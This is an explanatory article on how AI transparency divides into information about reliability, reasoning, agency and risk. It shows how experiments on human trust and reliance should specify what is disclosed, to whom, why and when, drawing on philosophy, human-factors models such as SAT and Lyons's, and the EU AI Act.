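# Kinds of AI transparency and how experiments on trust and reliance should specify them

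## What transparency, trust and reliance mean in studies of people using AI

Transparency, in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), refers to what people get to know about a system they use, oversee or answer for. The international standard ISO/IEC *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) has a similarly broad definition, under which a system is transparent when the people with a stake in it receive relevant information about it. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a count of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in which transparency was the most common principle. Much of its appeal rests on the assumption that people who can see more of a system will be better at deciding when to trust it. About 52% of the articles covered by *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI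 Interaction* (2023) pursue appropriate trust through transparency. Researchers test the assumption in experiments where people make decisions with a system's help and the researchers vary the information on the screen. The problem is that "information about a system" could mean nearly anything.

### One decision aid, four displays

A hypothetical hospital runs a program that checks chest scans overnight and flags some for a second look. In the morning, a radiologist opens each scan, sees whether it was flagged, and decides whether to send it to a colleague. The hospital asks four engineers to make the program transparent, and each designs a different display.

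One engineer adds a line showing that the program correctly sorted 900 of the last 1,000 scans with a confirmed diagnosis and that its confidence on the current scan is 70%. This is transparency about reliability, meaning information on how often, or in which cases, a system is right.

Another system draws an outline around a pale spot in the left lung and writes "irregular edge, larger than last year" beside it. This is transparency about reasoning, which means information about how or on what grounds a system reached an output. The outline doesn't show how often the system is wrong, and it can look persuasive even when the spot is harmless.

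Transparency about agency is information on whether an AI is acting, for whom, with what goals and with how much autonomy. The next display is a notice that gives this information: an AI system set the flag and no doctor has reviewed it, the hospital runs the system to shorten the waiting list, and the system can move scans down the queue without anyone's approval.

The last engineer writes that a tumour the program misses may go untreated until the next yearly scan, whereas a needless second look takes ten minutes of a colleague's time and gives the patient an anxious day. This is transparency about risk, which is information on what harm could follow from an error or action, how severe it would be and who would suffer it. In ordinary speech "risk" also covers how likely the harm is, but here the likelihood of an error belongs to reliability.

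Any of these displays could appear without the other three. A radiologist who knows the figure of 900 in 1,000 still doesn't know why the program flagged this particular scan, and one who knows how harmful a missed tumour is may not know how often the program misses one. In practice, the kinds of information overlap more than in this example, so an experimenter can change two of them with a single message. "Low confidence because the image is blurred" gives a reason as well as a confidence level. "The designers set the program to flag generously" describes a goal, but an alert reader will also infer from it that most of the errors are false alarms.

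This working division into four sorts information by the question a user might have, which suits experiments on users. The literature has no agreed list of kinds of transparency. The ISO/IEC standard sorts by the thing described: the context of a system, the system itself, the model inside it and the data. Larsson (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, also uses four headings, but they are explainability, how a system's workings are communicated to people, public literacy and the legal framework. There is also no agreement on how transparency relates to explanation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs that focuses particularly on military work, treats explainability as one component of transparency. The other is "display transparency", a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* instead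 treats transparency and explainability as parallel concepts, the first concerning how a system decides and the second why.

Policy documents add to the confusion. The 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, quoted in *Varieties of Transparency* by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, use "transparency" to cover explanations, awareness that one is dealing with an AI, and information on capabilities and limitations, but never define it. Andrada and colleagues see no fixed rule about which information a system's owners must disclose, since that depends on what someone is trying to judge. In one philosophical tradition, by contrast, a transparent tool is one that its user no longer notices.

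Still, the four kinds have a basis in the literature. The National Academies committee listed what researchers say a transparent system should convey, including its confidence, its reasons, its goals and the predicted consequences of its actions. The committee also found that the information in actual transparency studies "var[ies] widely".

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Experiments need to define their outcomes as carefully as their displays. Most authors go back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Trust in automation* also quotes what was then the most widely used definition in research on organisations, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable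 to what another party does. The definitions differ slightly because a willingness is closer to action than an attitude is, but experiments can combine them by treating trust as a person's attitude of willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The radiologist who feels comfortable leaving an unflagged scan alone on a busy morning trusts the program.

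Reliance is the behaviour of following or using a system's output. The radiologist relies on the program whenever its flag, or the lack of one, determines where the scan goes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisors, likewise distinguishes trust (accepting vulnerability) from reliance (acting on advice).

Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See explain this with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A radiologist may trust the program but ignore it because opening its panel takes longer than reading the scan. Another may distrust it but follow every flag because a hospital rule requires it.

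Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022; "XAI" is short for explainable AI) compares two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and defined trust as the percentage of cases in which they relied on the machine's prediction. Cheng and co-workers showed people an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale. Both teams used the word "trust", but only Cheng's measured an attitude. If someone grouped both results under "the effect of transparency on trust", any disagreement between them might come only from the choice of measure.

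### When reliance is appropriate

More reliance is good only if the advice is good. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, the radiologist sends on the scan when the program flags a real tumour, but overrules the program when it flags a harmless scar. Misuse is accepting wrong advice, as when the program misses a tumour and the radiologist clears the scan. Disuse is rejecting right advice, as when the program flags a tumour and the radiologist dismisses the flag. Recent papers mostly call these failures "over-reliance" and "under-reliance".

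Lee and See took the older words, "misuse" and "disuse", from Parasuraman and Riley, and use them more loosely, for whole patterns of dealing with a machine. Their example of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For too little trust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. An experiment can count misuse and disuse in individual decisions, and this narrower sense is the one that matters for scoring.

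A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Calibration therefore describes the person's trust rather than a single decision. For example, a radiologist has calibrated trust if she expects a program to be right about nine times in ten and it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The more recent *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* describes calibrated trust as trust that avoids both errors.

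Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose the program is right on 90 scans out of 100, and the radiologist knows this but cannot tell the good advice from the bad. Following all of it produces ten cases of misuse and none of disuse. If the radiologist instead overrules ten pieces of advice at random, because one in ten is wrong, on average nine of those ten will have been right. This produces nine cases of disuse, leaves nine of misuse, and lowers the number of correct decisions from 90 to 82. Knowing how often a system errs helps people decide how much to rely on it overall. To rely on it appropriately case by case, they also need some way to tell good advice from bad, either from the display or from their own reading of the scan.

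Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, criticize the usual definition of appropriate reliance as "outcome-graded", because it depends on how a decision turned out. They imagine a person who is historically right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain, deferring to the AI is sensible, but in the rare case where the AI errs, the decision counts as inappropriate under the outcome-graded definition. They prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which reliance is appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, given what could be known beforehand. This seems the better account of good sense in a single decision, but the outcome-graded definition is easier to score, because the researcher only has to know the right answers. It is therefore the meaning to assume when a study reports appropriate reliance without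 defining it, and a low score on it does not prove that participants made unreasonable decisions.

### What an experiment on transparency looks like

A controlled experiment compares people who use the same system with different displays. Suppose a researcher gives 200 radiologists the same 40 scans with the same advice from the program, which is right on 36 scans and wrong on four. Half of the radiologists, chosen at random, see only the advice. The other half also see the line about 900 correct scans in 1,000. Each version is a condition, and the version without the extra line is the control condition. The line is the manipulation, which is what the experimenter varies between conditions.

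The researcher then records the outcome. For trust, this could be a questionnaire score; for reliance, the share of advice that people followed; and for appropriate reliance, how often they accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Because the radiologists were assigned to groups at random and only the accuracy line differed, the researcher can attribute a difference in outcome to that line, provided the difference is larger than chance alone would readily produce.

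Most studies of appropriate reliance have participants decide on their own before they see the AI's advice, then let them revise their decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this kind of procedure in 20 of the 22 papers it reviewed. Researchers need the first decision because, if a radiologist sees the AI's flag from the start and sends the scan on, nobody can tell whether the radiologist would have done the same without it.

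*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) shows the form in a real study, an experiment in which 81 people each gave ratings under three conditions. The control condition was plain text with no disclosure. The second added a static "Made with AI" banner, which the paper describes as the current industry standard for transparency. The third had an indicator of "provenance density", which was high beside summaries grounded in sources and zero beside hallucinated ones, which contained invented content. The researchers kept the text column at the same width throughout so that a change of layout could not be mistaken for an effect of the disclosure. In the terms of the scan example, the banner is about agency, while the indicator is about the support behind a particular text and also happened to track which texts were sound.

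Other researchers use "transparency" for manipulations that have little in common with a banner or with each other. In *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity*, the "opaque" AI gives only a prediction and the "transparent" AI also gives information about how it reached the prediction, so the study concerns transparency about reasoning. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, one form of "automation transparency" is a confidence value that changes from trial to trial, which is information about reliability.

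So a result about one kind of transparency neither confirms nor contradicts a result about another. If an accuracy line changes how radiologists use the program and an outline round a pale spot does not, the two findings are compatible. Further experiments with outlines would not strengthen or weaken the finding about accuracy lines.

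## Deciding what is to be made visible, and to whom

An experimenter testing transparency has to decide what to disclose before building a display. Philosophers have proposed several ways of dividing up the options, but they were writing with ethics and scientific method in mind, and rarely experiments on users. Each proposal is therefore useful here to the extent that it would change what an experimenter does.

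### Seeing into a tool and seeing through it

Most demands for transparent AI are demands to see how a system works, which Andrada and colleagues call reflective transparency. They contrast it with transparency-in-use, which a tool has when a practised user can focus on the task without noticing the tool. A writer at a familiar word processor, for example, thinks about the sentence rather than the software.

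They divide reflective transparency further. Information transparency, the familiar sort, means disclosing facts that help people judge whether a system is fair, safe or effective. Material transparency covers a system's physical side, including the energy it uses and the labour behind its hardware. Transformational transparency covers how a system affects the people who use it. For example, heavy use of satellite navigation can change people's ability to find their way. All four displays in the hospital example provide information transparency. A note on the program's electricity use would fit none of the four kinds, but a warning that radiologists who rely on the program may lose some of their skill would fit under risk.

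A person can see into a tool without being able to see through it, and vice versa. Andrada and colleagues quote Wheeler, who pointed out in 2019 that someone may understand exactly how a device works while it is broken, and so keep noticing it. Conversely, someone may use a device without a thought and be unable to tell how it works. Andrada and colleagues give the example of Edgerank, the Facebook algorithm that chose which posts people saw. Users hardly noticed it and could find out very little about it.

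A panel of facts shows radiologists more, but it also gives them more to read, which makes the program harder to use fluently. If the group with the panel follows the program less often, the facts may have made them cautious, or the panel may have made the program harder to use. Giving a control group an equally large panel of facts that everyone already knows would help to separate these explanations, as would recording the time spent on each scan.

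Andrada and colleagues deal with the tension mainly through timing. A satnav that keeps interrupting a driver with reasons for its route is dangerous, but the same reasons are welcome while the driver is planning the journey. They doubt that a system can offer a high degree of both kinds of transparency at once. Experimenters describing a manipulation should therefore report when participants saw the information, as well as what they saw.

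They use "agency" to mean the human user's capacity to act and, in its stronger form, the capacity to reflect on how one acts and change it. Transparency about agency, by contrast, concerns the AI. They also leave open whether the same amount of transparency serves both a user's agency and well-placed trust, and they suspect that it may not.

### Which part of the machinery

Showing people how a program works could mean three things, which Creel distinguishes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Someone can have any of these without the others.

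Some faults are visible only in a particular run. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the instruments of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, and nobody would discover that by studying the algorithm or the code. Creel makes a similar point about scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same crimes, the bias enters through the arrest records, and someone who read only the code would miss it.

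A radiologist might learn that the program gives weight to irregular edges, which is functional transparency. She might instead learn that last night's scans came from a new machine whose images the program had never handled before, which is run transparency. A paper's abstract could describe either as "transparency about how the AI works". But the information about edges applies to every scan the program has read, whereas she can use the information about the machine to decide which night's flags to doubt, so it also informs her about reliability. Structural transparency would probably mean little to her but a great deal to the engineer who has to repair the program.

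Creel's distinctions also apply to software that generates explanations, such as LIME. To explain a single decision by a complicated model, LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour on similar cases, then lists the few factors that mattered most. For a diagnosis of flu, the list might be sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel counts this as functional transparency about one decision. But the simple model is not part of the original system, which did not reach its diagnosis by going through the list. An experiment with LIME therefore tests how people respond to an approximate summary of a decision. If the summary does not help them, a more faithful account still might.

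Experimenters can take only so much from this scheme, because Creel deals only with opacity that affects skilled and knowledgeable people. Creel deliberately leaves out secrecy and users who lack the training to understand what they see. Participants without that training may not understand even a perfectly accurate account of an algorithm.

Walmsley, in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency* (2020), uses "functional transparency" in a different sense, to mean transparency about a system's inner workings in general. Walmsley contrasts this with outward transparency, which concerns the relationship between a system, its developers, its users and the media. Outward transparency may be easy to achieve, but the inner workings are often much harder to reveal. For those cases, Walmsley turns to contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision.

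Contestability matters for experimental design because it is the power to challenge a decision, and a person may need more than information to use it. For example, a button that sends a scan to another doctor discloses nothing about the program. If an experimenter gives one group both an explanation and a review button, and the other group neither, the experimenter cannot tell whether the explanation or the button caused any difference between the groups.

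Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023), in *Three Levels of AI Transparency*, object that AI research often limits transparency to the algorithm. They propose three levels, algorithmic, interaction and social, to cover the user and society as well as the system. The levels are too broad to specify a manipulation, but they are useful for identifying what a study holds constant. If participants sit alone at identical screens and only the explanation varies, the result concerns the algorithmic level within one interface and one social setting. It might not hold on a ward where colleagues discuss every flag.

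### Opaque to whom

Much of this literature starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if the agent does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts one would need to know to account for the result. On this definition, the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, works out what follows when the people around a system have different jobs.

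Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending money to an applicant. The bank teller who types in the data needs to know to enter a date of birth as year, month, day. The back-office employee who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors affected the decision, and an inspector wants to know whether the program has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. The engineers who maintain the program need to know about the variables between input and output, because they can change those.

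Zednik sorts these needs with questions borrowed from the vision scientist David Marr. Tellers mostly ask what the system does. Applicants, inspectors and the employees who decide ask why it does it, while engineers ask how it does it and where in the hardware. A good answer to "why" often identifies a pattern in the world that the system has picked up, rather than something inside the machine. Zednik illustrates this with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network learned to detect the weather instead.

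Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* draws on other authors to distinguish not knowing how a model operates from not knowing what it represents. Learning one may not reveal the other. The distinction fits the tank story, where an engineer could have listed every connection in the network without noticing the role of the clouds. A soldier who had no idea what a neural network is could have immediately understood an explanation that its output depended on the sky, and known to distrust it.

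This complicates experiments with stand-ins, because a member of the public who plays a loan officer for ten minutes sees the officer's screen without knowing what 0.794 means to an officer. If an explanation makes no difference to such a participant, it may be useless, or it may require knowledge that only a real officer has. Researchers can recruit people who do the job, or teach participants what the job requires and test whether they learned it. Even then, people in the same job will differ in background knowledge and training. Zednik acknowledges these differences but sets them aside to concentrate on roles. Experimenters cannot do so as easily, because if a display is transparent to half of the participants and opaque to the rest, the average result may describe neither half.

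Larsson and co-authors raise the question of audience in relation to AI literacy, and add a concern about fairness. Whoever is named as the audience also has to read, understand and act on the information. Disclosure to consumers can thus leave individuals to do scrutiny that a regulator might do better. An experiment on consumers could find that a notice works as intended without showing that consumers were the right people to receive it.

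### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers deny that people need to see a system's reasoning to rely on it justifiably. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from computer simulations with far more steps than any human could check. If scientists had to check the steps before they could justifiably believe a result, there would be very few results they could believe.

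Durán and Formanek's way out is computational reliabilism, a version of Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. One good cup from it makes another good cup more likely, in a way that one lucky cup from a bad machine does not, and the drinker need not know about the plumbing. For simulations, Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reliability:

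- verification and validation, which means checking the program against the mathematics and its results against measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that quite different models share
- a history of similar implementations that worked or failed
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning, where "reliable" means more than "accurate". In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It was right about 95% of the time. They tested whether overfitting explained this result by retraining the network with randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting was not the explanation. Durán still regards the system as unreliable because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances,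 and no body of scientific knowledge supports inferring it from a face.

The hospital's accuracy line therefore seems incomplete. "900 of the last 1,000" is a track record, and Durán holds that reliability also depends on how a system would perform across an appropriate range of cases. A display based on this view would show who tested the program, on which patients, and whether other hospitals had found problems with it. It would still provide transparency only about reliability, because it would not explain how the program reads a scan. Experimenters who want to test whether reliability information is enough should probably include a fuller display like this, because a percentage alone represents the theory poorly.

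On a strict reliabilist view, a radiologist could be justified in following a reliable program even if she knew nothing of its record, so no display would be necessary. Durán and Formanek soften this view by requiring researchers who consider a checking method reliable to be able to give reasons for thinking so. Experimenters need the softer view, because a program's record cannot affect people's behavior if nobody has seen it.

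Creel defends transparency against Humphreys, who had suggested treating some models as black boxes and improving them by trial and error, and against Lenhard and Winsberg, who thought one form of transparency unattainable for some climate models. The paper does not address Durán. Creel grants that a system's record of success matters, but argues that people who treat a system purely as an instrument cannot give certain kinds of scientific explanation, which require knowledge of the parts and how they interact. They also find it harder to detect artefacts, meaning results that the designers neither expected nor wanted.

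In one of Creel's examples, researchers at Google made an image-recognition network generate pictures of what it detected under the label "dumbbell", and the pictures contained arms. Its training images had apparently included few dumbbells without someone lifting them. The network's success rate alone would hardly have revealed this. In an example from cosmology, scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results, which is the sort of external check that a reliabilist recommends. The comparison revealed coding errors that the field had not known about, but the scientists had to examine details of the implementation to fix them and get the packages to agree.

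Durán objects that a system's own functions cannot justify its output without circularity. An account of which facial features Wu and Zhang's network used would not make its verdicts more credible. That seems correct, but such an account could make them less credible, because anyone who learned that the network relied on the curve of a mouth would have a reason to ignore it. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of explanations might say something similar. Insight into a system's reasoning may therefore be more useful for exposing bad advice than for confirming good advice, and a study that measures only whether explanations increase trust would miss this use.

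Whether someone needs to see how a program works internally depends largely on what they want to do. A physicist who wants an explanation, or an engineer looking for artefacts, does need to. A radiologist deciding about one scan may not, but the program's overall record will not show her which of this morning's flags are wrong. A stated reason might help her spot a wrong flag, for example if the program has written "irregular edge" beside what is plainly a rib. A confidence figure for each scan might also help, and she would not have to follow any reasoning to use it.

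In their review *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) want people to be vigilant, which they place midway between rejecting algorithms and following them complacently. They suggest that confidence and performance figures, along with a flexible division of tasks between person and machine, may be more useful than explanations. However, in at least one experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency improved accuracy and raised trust ratings, whereas information about the automation's confidence did neither. Reliance without insight may be justified on philosophical grounds, but we need experiments to learn which kind of information helps people rely well.

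### Object, audience, purpose and moment

Experimenters can apply these distinctions by writing a short specification before they design the interface, stating what will be disclosed, to whom, why and when.

The object to be made visible should be narrow enough that two engineers working separately would build much the same thing. "The program's confidence on the current scan, as a percentage" is narrow enough, but "how the program works" is not. The audience is a role together with what people in that role already know. The purpose is whatever the audience should be able to do better with the information, and it determines the outcome to measure. If the purpose is to catch wrong flags, a rise in trust does not show success. The moment matters because a confidence figure that appears before the radiologist has looked at the scan may influence what she sees in it, while one that appears afterwards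 affects an opinion she has already formed. Once these decisions are made, Lyons's model and the SAT (situation awareness-based agent transparency) model can help designers choose the contents of the display.

The European Union's AI Act shows why the word "transparency" cannot replace such a specification. Articles 13 and 50 both use the word in their titles. Article 13 applies to high-risk systems, which include programs that assess individuals' creditworthiness, like the one in Zednik's example. Article 50 covers several situations, including chatbots and deepfakes.

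| | Article 13 (high-risk systems) | Article 50 (chatbots) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the output and oversee the system | The fact that one is dealing with an AI |
| Audience | The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank | The person talking to the system |
| Purpose | To interpret the output and use it appropriately | To avoid mistaking a machine for a human |
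| Moment | With the system, in its instructions for use | At the first interaction at the latest |

In the terms used here, Article 13 mostly concerns reliability and risk, and Article 50 concerns agency. An experiment in which people learn that they are talking to a chatbot can provide evidence about Article 50, but not about whether Article 13 works. Loan applicants would also be the wrong people to test Article 13 on, because the instructions it requires go to the bank, and other provisions govern what applicants learn. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, observed while the Act was still a draft that scholars often reduce transparency to the explanation of algorithms. Explanation is a small part of Article 13, and the chatbot rule does not require it.

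Laws settle some of what must be made visible and to whom. Where they don't, researchers can ask the people concerned, as Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues did at Geneva University Hospitals for *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026). Their panel of about 30 people included clinicians, patients, carers, medical students and software developers. Nearly half of those who answered the opening questionnaire had never come across the idea of AI transparency.

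The method consists of six workshops, each building on the one before. Participants first answered open questions without a framework and produced 275 comments. They then sorted possible items of transparency into essential, useful and accessory. In the third workshop, they considered five uses of AI, from a public chatbot about symptoms to a system that recommends treatment, and rated the minimum transparency they would need to accept each one. They repeated the ratings after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation techniques can and cannot do. Lawyers answered participants' questions in the fifth workshop, and participants voted on concrete solutions in the last.

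Most participants (84%) considered the ability to request human review of an automated decision essential, the highest share for any item. The factors behind a decision, the training data and the model's confidence followed at 68% each. Only 4% considered information on environmental impact essential, so material transparency had little support in this hospital. The minimum that participants demanded was higher when the AI was more deeply involved, rising from about 6.5 out of 10 for the public information tool to more than 7.7 for treatment. The briefing changed these ratings by at most a quarter of a point, which is small compared with the differences between participants.

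The Geneva results are a good source of things an experiment could make visible. The panel's favourite, human review, is contestability in Walmsley's sense, so a study that offered it to one group would vary what people can do as well as what they know. The results are less informative about audience than the mixed panel might suggest, because Bjelogrlic and colleagues deliberately put clinicians, patients and students in the same small groups. This helps people hear one another's reasons but makes it hard to see whether a nurse and a patient want different things.

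The study is weakest in how it connects transparency to its purpose. Bjelogrlic and colleagues hope that transparency will lead to appropriate reliance, but they asked how much transparency participants would need to accept a use. A doctor could find a system's disclosures entirely acceptable and still follow its worst advice. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are stated preferences from one self-selected panel, and they plan to measure reliance on tools already in use at the hospital.

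Such a follow-up could test the effect of showing the model's confidence, one of the items that 68% called essential. The object might be the program's confidence on the current scan, the audience radiologists on the morning shift, and the moment just after they have recorded their own reading. The purpose would be for them to overrule more of the wrong flags without overruling more of the right ones. Another study might show the same percentage to patients deciding whether to ask for a second opinion. Patients cannot read the scan, so "70%" will not help them recognize a wrong flag, though it may affect how worried they are and what they decide. The patient study would therefore need a different outcome measure, and its result would not predict what the radiologists do.

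## Turning the decision into a display

Once a specification exists, someone must turn it into words and icons. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have proposed several models of what a display should contain. The three most relevant here came from work on automation and robots, where one person often oversees machines that act partly on their own. Researchers in this field call such a machine, or the software that directs it, an agent.

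### Three models of what to show

Lee and See described three bases for trusting automation. Performance is what the automation does now and has done before, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) applies the three bases to an unmanned vehicle. The operator should know that the vehicle's current purpose is to detect threats along a route, and whether its algorithm identifies threats or only monitors an area. The operator should also know that the vehicle is unreliable on certain terrain but accurate at marking threats with a laser pointer.

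Lee and See were explaining what trust is based on, not how to design a display. According to Chen and colleagues, Lee proposed in 2012 that operators should see a system's performance, process and purpose, along with the history of each, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm them. These three bases correspond well to reliability, reasoning and agency, but none corresponds to risk. An operator could know all three for a vehicle and still not know who would be hurt if it went wrong.

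Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, objected that earlier studies had looked at explanations of odd behaviour or at reliability figures in isolation, and proposed a longer list for robots. Most of the list is robot-to-human transparency, meaning what a robot conveys about itself and its surroundings. It has four parts, which Lyons calls models:

- the intentional model, which covers why the robot exists and the broad principles on which it deals with people, including whether it may override an order
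- the task model, which covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors
- the analytical model, which covers how it reaches decisions
- the environment model, which covers its picture of the terrain, the weather, possible hostility and time pressure

In one of Lyons's examples, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows it is checking for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it is returning to base will suspect a fault. If the robot also reports that its sensors detect signs of life poorly in mountains, the operator can send human searchers instead. Lyons puts both the robot's current activity and its sensors' limits in the task model, although the first is about agency and the second about reliability.

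The rest of the list is robot-of-human transparency, what a robot conveys about its understanding of the person. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which tasks and how autonomously the robot is operating, so it concerns agency. The human state model covers the person's workload, emotions and fatigue, and fits none of the four kinds because it is about the user. It would also be hard to test as a display, because Lyons expects the robot to act on what it senses, for example by taking control from a tired driver. Participants with such a robot would get different help as well as different information.

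Lyons does not expect the screen to convey everything, since training can teach people the robot's purpose and how it makes decisions before they use it. Lyons also advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deeper understanding might change how they treat it. Experimenters who explain the robot's purpose and decision process on the screen instead of in training are testing a display with more information than a trained operator would need.

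### One recommendation at three levels

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, built the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model partly on Lee and See's three bases. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them, and the model takes its levels from Mica Endsley's theory of it. In her theory, a pilot might first perceive three enemy aircraft, then understand what their positions imply about their objectives, and then project what they will do next.

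The SAT model has a level of information to support each step. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its projections, including predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that the model still often guides display design.

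Suppose a guard at a base oversees a drone and a wheeled robot. One night a sensor detects somebody at the north fence, and planning software recommends sending the drone. The guard's screen might show the following:

- Level 1: "Goal: identify the person at the north fence. Proposed action: send the drone by the eastern route. Drone battery: 80%."
- Level 2: "The drone can get there sooner than the wheeled robot, and its camera works in the dark. The western route crosses a no-fly zone."
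- Level 3: "The drone should arrive in four minutes. Chance of identifying the person: 70%. The wind report is two hours old, so the arrival time is uncertain. If the drone loses power on this route, it may fall on people using the footpath."

The first message is mostly about agency, though the guard can't tell from it whether the drone will take off without approval. The second gives reasons. The third combines a warning about the footpath, which concerns risk, with an arrival time, which is a forecast and fits none of the four kinds.

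The 70% is the chance that the plan will work, not the chance that the software has chosen the better plan. If the drone had a 30% chance of identifying the person and the wheeled robot only 10%, the software could be almost certain that the drone was the better choice. A guard who read the 30% as the software's confidence in its advice would reject a good recommendation. Experimenters should therefore make clear on the screen which probability they mean.

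The table shows where each kind of transparency appears in the three models. The models were designed for other purposes, so some placements are debatable.

| | Lee and See | Lyons | SAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance | Task model (capabilities, errors); environment model (limits in current conditions) | Level 3 (uncertainty, likelihood of error, past performance); Level 2 (past performance) |
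| Reasoning | Process | Analytical model | Level 2 |
| Agency | Purpose | Intentional model; task model (goals, progress); teamwork model | Level 1 (goals, intentions, proposed actions) |
| Risk | No counterpart | Environment model (possible hostility) | Level 3 (predicted consequences, if harmful); Level 2 (risk as a constraint) |
| None of the four | | Human state model | Level 1 (equipment status); Level 3 (neutral forecasts) |

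Risk is the kind most easily left out, because no model has a part devoted to how severe a harm would be and who would suffer it. A designer could fill in every part of a model without mentioning the people on the footpath.

Designers also have to choose how to display the information. For Level 2, Chen and colleagues describe a map on which the vehicles that could arrive soonest have the largest icons, and each icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can quickly see why the software didn't choose the nearest vehicle. Chen and colleagues found the research on displaying uncertainty far from clear, but they suggest considering ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities.

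For military displays, they also recommend giving the chance of success rather than of failure, because people tend to take more risks when the same odds are presented as losses. Guards might respond differently to "70% chance of identifying the person" and "30% chance of failing to identify the person", even though both carry the same information. Studies should therefore report the exact wording as part of the manipulation.

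### Adding the levels together

In Endsley's theory, each step builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues did not think the levels of a display had to work this way and called them "simply different aspects" of transparency. They suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, which would mean showing Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2.

Experimenters have mostly stacked the levels anyway, showing one group Level 1, the next Levels 1 and 2, and the last all three. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that all of them increased transparency cumulatively in this way, whether or not they used the SAT model. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* even describes the SAT model's three tiers as Level 1, Level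 1 + 2 and Level 1 + 2 + 3.

Suppose guards who see all three messages reject more bad recommendations than guards who see only the first. The improvement could come from the reasons, the 70%, the age of the wind report or the warning about the footpath. Comparing the full display with one showing only Levels 1 and 2 narrows the cause to Level 3, but Level 3 contains information about both reliability and risk. The result of that comparison also applies only to guards who have seen the reasons. The age of the wind report, for example, may be useful mainly to a guard who knows the drone was chosen for its speed.

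The fullest display also contains the most text. As with the radiologists' panel of facts, a poor result might come from the extra reading rather than from any particular kind of information.

A stacked design is reasonable for a manufacturer who wants to know whether a complete package works better than a bare recommendation, but it is a poor way to find out which kind of transparency matters. Later vehicle-control experiments try to solve this problem by separating the additions.

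### The same level with different contents

Two teams can follow the SAT model and still build different displays. Chen and colleagues list past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3, so one team could show a drone's record of successful flights with the reasons at Level 2, and another could show it with the projections at Level 3. If both teams then tested "Level 2 transparency", only the first would be testing the effect of a track record.

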